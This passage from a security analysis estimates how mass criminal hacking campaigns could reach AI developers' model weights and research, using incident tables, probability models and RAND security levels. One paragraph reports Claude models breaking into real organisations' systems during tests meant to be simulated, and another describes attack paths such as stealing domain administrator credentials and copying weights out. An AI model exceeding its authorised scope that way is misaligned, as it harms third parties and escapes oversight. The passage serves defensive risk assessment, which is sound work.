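| Nuance | May 2023 | Ran MOVEit | Data on about 1.2 million people | Anything beyond MOVEit | Cl0p |
| Unnamed users of Ray | September 2023 to March 2024 | Ran Ray open to the internet | Computing power and scrambled passwords taken; models exposed | No statement | Unidentified cryptocurrency miners |
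| Unnamed users of Ray | Seen in November 2025, possibly from September 2024 | Ran Ray open to the internet | Computing power and database passwords taken; weights and source code exposed | No statement | IronErn440 and rival miners |
| Amazon | Data from May 2023, leaked in November 2024 | Supplier, reportedly through MOVEit | Staff contact details | Amazon and AWS systems | Probably Cl0p; leaked by Nam3L3ss |
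| OpenAI | March 2026 | Poisoned package (Axios) | Signing certificate exposed, probably not taken | User data, systems, intellectual property | North Korean group, according to Google |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Poisoned package (TanStack) | Some credentials taken; signing certificates exposed | Customer data, production systems, intellectual property | Not named by OpenAI |
| Anthropic (targeted) | Disclosed October 2026 | Outside business software | Internal messages, transcripts, salary details, contacts | Customer conversations, source code, weights | Cathedral's researchers |

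OpenAI and Anthropic are the clear frontier developers in the table. Amazon also builds large models, but the supplier held only contact details for Amazon staff. None of these cases shows criminals using a software flaw in a mass campaign to get into a frontier developer's own systems. The two untargeted attacks that got in used poisoned packages, and Google linked one of them to a state.

The evidence is stronger for other AI companies. Nuance lost data in a clear case of mass exploitation, and the Ray attacks show that criminals can gain control of machines that hold AI models even if they have no particular interest in the models.

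### What a short list can't show

Most of these cases became public for reasons that wouldn't apply to a theft of weights or research. Nuance had to notify patients. OpenAI needed its Mac users to install new versions of its apps. The Amazon data appeared on a hacking forum, and security companies publicised the Ray and Anthropic cases. If a criminal quietly copied a research document that contained no personal data, the developer might have no customers to warn, and outsiders might never find out. The list therefore probably overrepresents stolen personal data and underrepresents stolen research.

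A developer also can't disclose an intrusion that it hasn't noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were meant to be simulated. Two of the three reportedly didn't know until Anthropic told them (UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*). The earliest break-in was in April, according to *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026), and Anthropic found the break-ins only by going back through 141,006 test runs. A criminal gang wouldn't have notified the organisations it broke into, so similar intrusions by criminals could have stayed undiscovered for longer. Three organisations are too few to show how often intrusions go unnoticed, and frontier developers probably watch their networks more closely than most organisations do.

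A company's statement that it found "no evidence" of further access means little if its logs wouldn't have recorded that access. OpenAI hired an outside firm to help investigate both of its incidents, which makes its findings more credible than an internal check alone would. In the TanStack case, it went further and said it had confirmed that the attackers took only credentials from the code repositories, but the public can't check that claim or the "no evidence" statements.

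There are also very few frontier developers, so there would be few cases even if the risk were substantial. Suppose there are ten of them, and consider a period of four years, or 40 developer-years. If *r* is each developer's yearly chance of a break-in through mass exploitation and *d* is the share of break-ins that become public, the chance of hearing about none at all is:

*(1 − rd)⁴⁰*

The table gives this chance for three levels of risk. The highest, 23%, comes from the earlier example of a developer with five exposed products.

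| Yearly risk for each developer | All break-ins become public | Half do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 36% | 82% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 13% | 67% |
| 23% | Less than 0.01% | 0.8% | 39% |

If the yearly risk of a break-in were 5% and half of all break-ins became public, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no public case. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is low. It does count against a risk as high as 23%, unless most break-ins stay hidden.

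The formula assumes that the developers' risks are independent, but several developers may run the same products. That makes it more likely than the table shows that there would be no cases at all, so the public record is an even poorer guide to the risk.

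## How far a mass campaign gets towards model weights

Attackers who get into an AI developer's systems through a mass campaign usually still have much to do before they can copy its model weights. The process has five steps, and the campaigns described so far reached different points in it.

| Step | What the attacker needs | Mass campaign that got this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get a foothold | An exploit for a product the developer exposes to the internet | Cl0p, through MOVEit |
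| 2. Take logins or keys from the first server | A script that copies stored passwords | DearCry's operators, on Exchange servers |
| 3. Control more of the network | A login with wide powers, or more exploits | Some of the attackers who used ProxyLogon |
| 4. Reach a machine that holds the weights | An authorised account, or a flaw in that machine's software | The miners on Ray clusters, who started here |
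| 5. Copy the weights out | Enough time and a fast enough connection | None known |

The first two steps suit a mass campaign because every copy of a product works in much the same way. A script that copies the passwords from one Exchange server will work on thousands of others. From the third step on, each victim's network is different, and somebody has to work out how its systems connect. At this point the SolarWinds hackers narrowed 18,000 possible victims down to about 200. A criminal gang has less labour to spare than those hackers did, so it will usually stop at the first or second step.

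But a developer can make its weights easier to reach by accident. The owners of the Ray clusters did so when they put the program that ran their models on the open internet. If a developer sent weights to a partner through a file-transfer server, an attacker who broke into that server would find the weights among the files.

### What attackers find on the first server

A file-transfer server mainly holds files that people have put there to send. In the MOVEit campaign, Cl0p apparently took those files and went no further. The gang has implied that it stopped there by choice. Sophos' *Clop ransomware leak site shows increased activity* reports that, after its GoAnywhere campaign, the gang said it had taken only the files on the servers but could have moved through its victims' networks and deployed ransomware.

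The claim is plausible, although a gang demanding money has good reason to exaggerate. File-transfer servers can also hold passwords and keys for other systems. Google Cloud's *Comprehensive defense containment and hardening strategies for MOVEit Transfer* advises owners to change the access keys for their Azure cloud storage and the passwords of service accounts, which programs use to log in to other systems. It also recommends blocking the remote-administration tools that attackers use to move between machines.

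A mail server is usually more useful to an intruder because it holds everyone's messages and often has accounts with wide powers over the rest of the network. Microsoft's *Defending Exchange servers under attack* (2020), written the year before the ProxyLogon attacks, warned that attackers who took over these accounts could gain "complete control of the network".

In March 2021, Microsoft reported that many organisations ran backup programs on their Exchange servers using a domain administrator account, which controls the computers and logins in a Windows network. An attacker on such a server could steal that account's password without breaking into any other machine. On some servers where DearCry's operators had run their script, attackers gained domain administrator powers and tried to copy Active Directory, the database of a Windows network's accounts. A successful copy would have given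 them every password in the database.

Other attackers used Exchange's own commands to collect information about users and the network. Lemon Duck's operators used victims' mailboxes to send emails containing their malware. An attacker who wanted to reach the few people with access to a model could do the same, since employees are more likely to trust a message from a colleague's real address.

An attack on a mail server can therefore get a gang to the third step with little extra work. But controlling the office network doesn't always give the gang access to the weights. If a developer keeps its training machines on a separate network with separate logins, the office network's administrator password won't work on them.

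### Storage, access and interfaces

RAND's security levels are meant to make the last two steps difficult. At SL2, a developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and nobody may save them as an ordinary file on an ordinary file system. The network can still hold several copies, so the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines used for nothing else, and researchers can't make their own copies.

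RAND warns that a thief can steal the weights from an otherwise secure company if the company has a less secure copy somewhere. Such copies are a particular problem in a mass campaign, because an untargeted attacker takes whatever is on the server they happen to reach.

SL3 also limits who can use the weights. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on them with limited output, 50 work on them directly in an isolated network, and 20 make full copies. In a company of 5,000, that is no more than 170 people, or 3.4%, so a password stolen from an ordinary employee probably wouldn't help an attacker reach the weights. From SL2 on, people also need a physical security key for sensitive actions.

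Attackers can get around some of these checks, for example because an administrator can often change other people's access. Kutscher reports that attackers also steal session cookies and tokens, which tell a system that someone has already logged in. RAND limits the use of a stolen cookie or token by requiring the physical key again for every sensitive action, or after a short interval such as 60 seconds.

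At SL3, even authorised people can't read the weights directly. RAND describes three kinds of interface for them. They can send inputs to the model and receive only its outputs, run any code they like on a machine that lets very little data out, or work freely on a computer with no outside connections. The first kind is hard to design, because an attacker could extract all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns just one. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives full access to the weights, so it meets none of the three standards. A developer that still uses it can't rely on this control, since an intruder with a researcher's login could read the weights.

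### Illustration: copying a 2-terabyte model

Suppose an attacker reaches a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits, and copies them over a connection of 100 megabits a second:

*16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours*

Cl0p took files from some MOVEit servers within minutes, so a 44-hour copy gives the developer's staff much longer to notice. But Cl0p attacked over a long holiday weekend, which lasts more than 44 hours. Data centre connections are also often much faster, and at 10 gigabits a second the copy takes 27 minutes.

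The size of the weights therefore gives little protection unless the developer also limits how much data can leave. For the second kind of interface at SL3, RAND's example limit is a total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, its example is 5%, but the limit covers every connection out of the protected area, and hardware such as low-bandwidth cables enforces it.

A thief may not need the full 2 terabytes. The table is based on 16 bits per weight, but RAND notes that models still perform fairly well at 4 bits. It also notes that part of a model, such as a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

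| What the attacker copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second | At 5% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 27 minutes | 20 years | 100 years |
| 4-bit version | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 7 minutes | 5 years | 25 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 gigabytes | 3 hours | Under 2 minutes | 15 months | 6 years |

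Because smaller copies can be useful, RAND recommends setting the limit as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. But one of its examples is much looser, suggesting that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, these accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of a 2-terabyte model. An intruder with one stolen account would get only 12 gigabytes a year, so the loose quota matters mainly if the attacker takes over the system that manages the accounts.

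The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about output limits. Some found them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The limits might be inconvenient for a popular chatbot. Capping a year's output at 5% of the size of a 2-terabyte model would allow roughly 3 kilobytes a second, or about 500 words, and a popular chatbot produces far more text than that. The developer would have to spread the work over many protected copies or accept a higher limit.

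Even a fairly loose limit should work against a gang with no particular target, because it can make money from thousands of other victims and has no reason to wait months for one model.

### Illustration: two layers of security

Suppose a mass campaign has a 30% chance of getting a foothold at a developer, and two independent layers of security protect the weights, each of which fails 10% of the time. The chance that the attacker gets through to the weights is:

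*30% × 10% × 10% = 0.3%*

With four layers, as at SL4, it falls to 0.003%. These percentages are invented, and they assume that the attacker tries to go further. A gang that wants only the files on the first server won't test the other layers.

Multiplying the percentages is correct only if the layers are independent. RAND defines layers as independent when the security team believes each would stay secure even if all the others failed completely. It tells developers to test each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security.

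Shared logins break the sum. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the foothold gives the attacker a login that opens every layer, such as an administrator's password from a mail server. If *f* is the chance of a foothold, *c* the chance of finding such a login, *p* the chance that a layer fails on its own and *n* the number of layers, the chance of reaching the weights is:

*f × (c + (1 − c) × pⁿ)*

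With two layers, this gives 1.8%, six times the original figure.

If both layers use the same product, an exploit that gets an attacker through the first also works on the second, so the second layer adds no protection and the chance rises to 3%. If the developer also uses that product at the edge of its network, where the mass campaign got in, the same exploit may get the attacker through every layer. If it does, the chance of reaching the weights equals the chance of gaining a foothold.

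| | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent layers | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 5% chance that one login opens every layer | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Same product in every layer | 3% | 3% |
| Same product in every layer and at the edge | 30% | 30% |

Going from two layers to four cuts the risk a hundredfold if the layers are independent, but hardly at all if one login might open them all. In the second case, a developer would gain much more from separating its logins than from adding layers.

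Security layers are hard to keep entirely separate. RAND itself recommends single sign-on from SL1, because it leaves attackers fewer ways to try to log in. But anyone who controls the sign-on can get through every layer that accepts it. Similarly, layers on separate virtual machines can depend on the same underlying software, such as VMware ESX, in which Chinese spies exploited a zero-day.

Criminals already look for these shared systems. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware gangs targeted the services that manage logins and the systems that control virtual machines. They did this to stop victims from recovering their data, but a thief could use the same systems to reach the weights. He recommends giving such systems the strictest access limits in the company.

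### Selling the foothold

A gang that stops at the first or second step can still pass its access to someone who wants to go further. Microsoft noted in 2021 that ransomware attackers often buy access from brokers who have already broken into the systems. If a gang found an AI developer among its 2,000 victims, it would need only one buyer who wanted the weights, and that buyer could then concentrate on stealing them from that one company.

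There is good evidence that criminals pass access to one another, which is the best reason to doubt that shallow break-ins are harmless. Help Net Security reports that one group broke in and handed access to another in 9% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. According to Kutscher, 10% of all intrusions in 2025 started from an earlier break-in. For ransomware cases, the share was 30%, double that of 2024.

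Kutscher also reports that the median time between the first break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is too little time to identify a victim, find a buyer and agree a price, so the groups must have made arrangements beforehand. Mandiant says the groups that break in increasingly work directly with partners instead of selling access on underground markets. They often install the partner's malware during the first infection, so the partner can start work at once, whoever the victim is.

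These figures describe criminals helping other criminals, often through malicious advertisements and similar tricks. They aren't evidence that anyone has sold a foothold at an AI developer to a buyer who wanted weights. Still, they suggest that developers should follow Kutscher's advice to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because a more dangerous group may already have access.

Deliberately selling the access to someone who wants model weights would take longer, because the gang first has to notice whom it has broken into. In the meantime, the developer has a chance to find the intruder, and the gang may lose its access.

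If the sale succeeds, the developer faces a much stronger attacker. Suppose the chance of a foothold is again 30%, there is a 10% chance that the gang sells it to a capable state in time, and the state has a 50% chance of getting through each of two layers. The chance of theft by this route is:

*30% × 10% × 50% × 50% = 0.75%*

That is more than twice the original gang's 0.3%, although these figures are also invented. A developer that chose its inner defences to stop only the gang would have underestimated the risk.

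The danger a sale adds depends on the buyer. A leading state agency can usually find its own zero-day, so a sale would save it some work, but it could probably have got in anyway. A sale makes more difference to a buyer who has the money and skill to go after the weights but no good way in.

### Why algorithmic insights are more exposed

Researchers discuss their work in messages and write it up in documents. An attacker who wants algorithmic insights may therefore need to breach only a mail server, which is just the first of five steps towards the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that conventional attacks, such as breaking into employees' computers or intercepting their communications, become "primary threats" when the target is algorithmic insights.

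The controls used for weights are hard to apply to insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that keeping weights off laptops from SL2 onwards rules out entire categories of attack. But researchers need insights on their own computers to do their jobs, and isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Encrypting emails on their way to the mail server doesn't help if the attacker controls the server and can read them there.

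Training code is too small for output limits to protect it. A complete training system may have only tens of thousands of lines of code, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. An attacker could copy that code in less than a second at 100 megabits a second. Even through an interface limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's strictest examples for weights, copying it would take five hours.

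Insights can also be very valuable. According to research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole eight months of a developer's progress could match the developer's results with, very roughly, half as much computing power.

A criminal gang would struggle to use this value itself, because a training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The gang could sell the method to such a buyer, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but would first have to recognise it among the files of thousands of victims. It might also have to act quickly, because some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before others make the same discovery or a better one.

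Mass campaigns are probably not the main way insights leak. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who say too much in conversation or at conferences. But those leaks usually reveal what one person knows, whereas an intruder on a mail server could copy a whole research team's messages.

Dividing information into compartments reduces what any one server or employee's account can reveal, but a developer's own AI tools can undo some of this protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code might show employees information they aren't allowed to see. An intruder with one employee's login could question the assistant instead of breaking into more machines, unless the developer limits the assistant to that employee's access.
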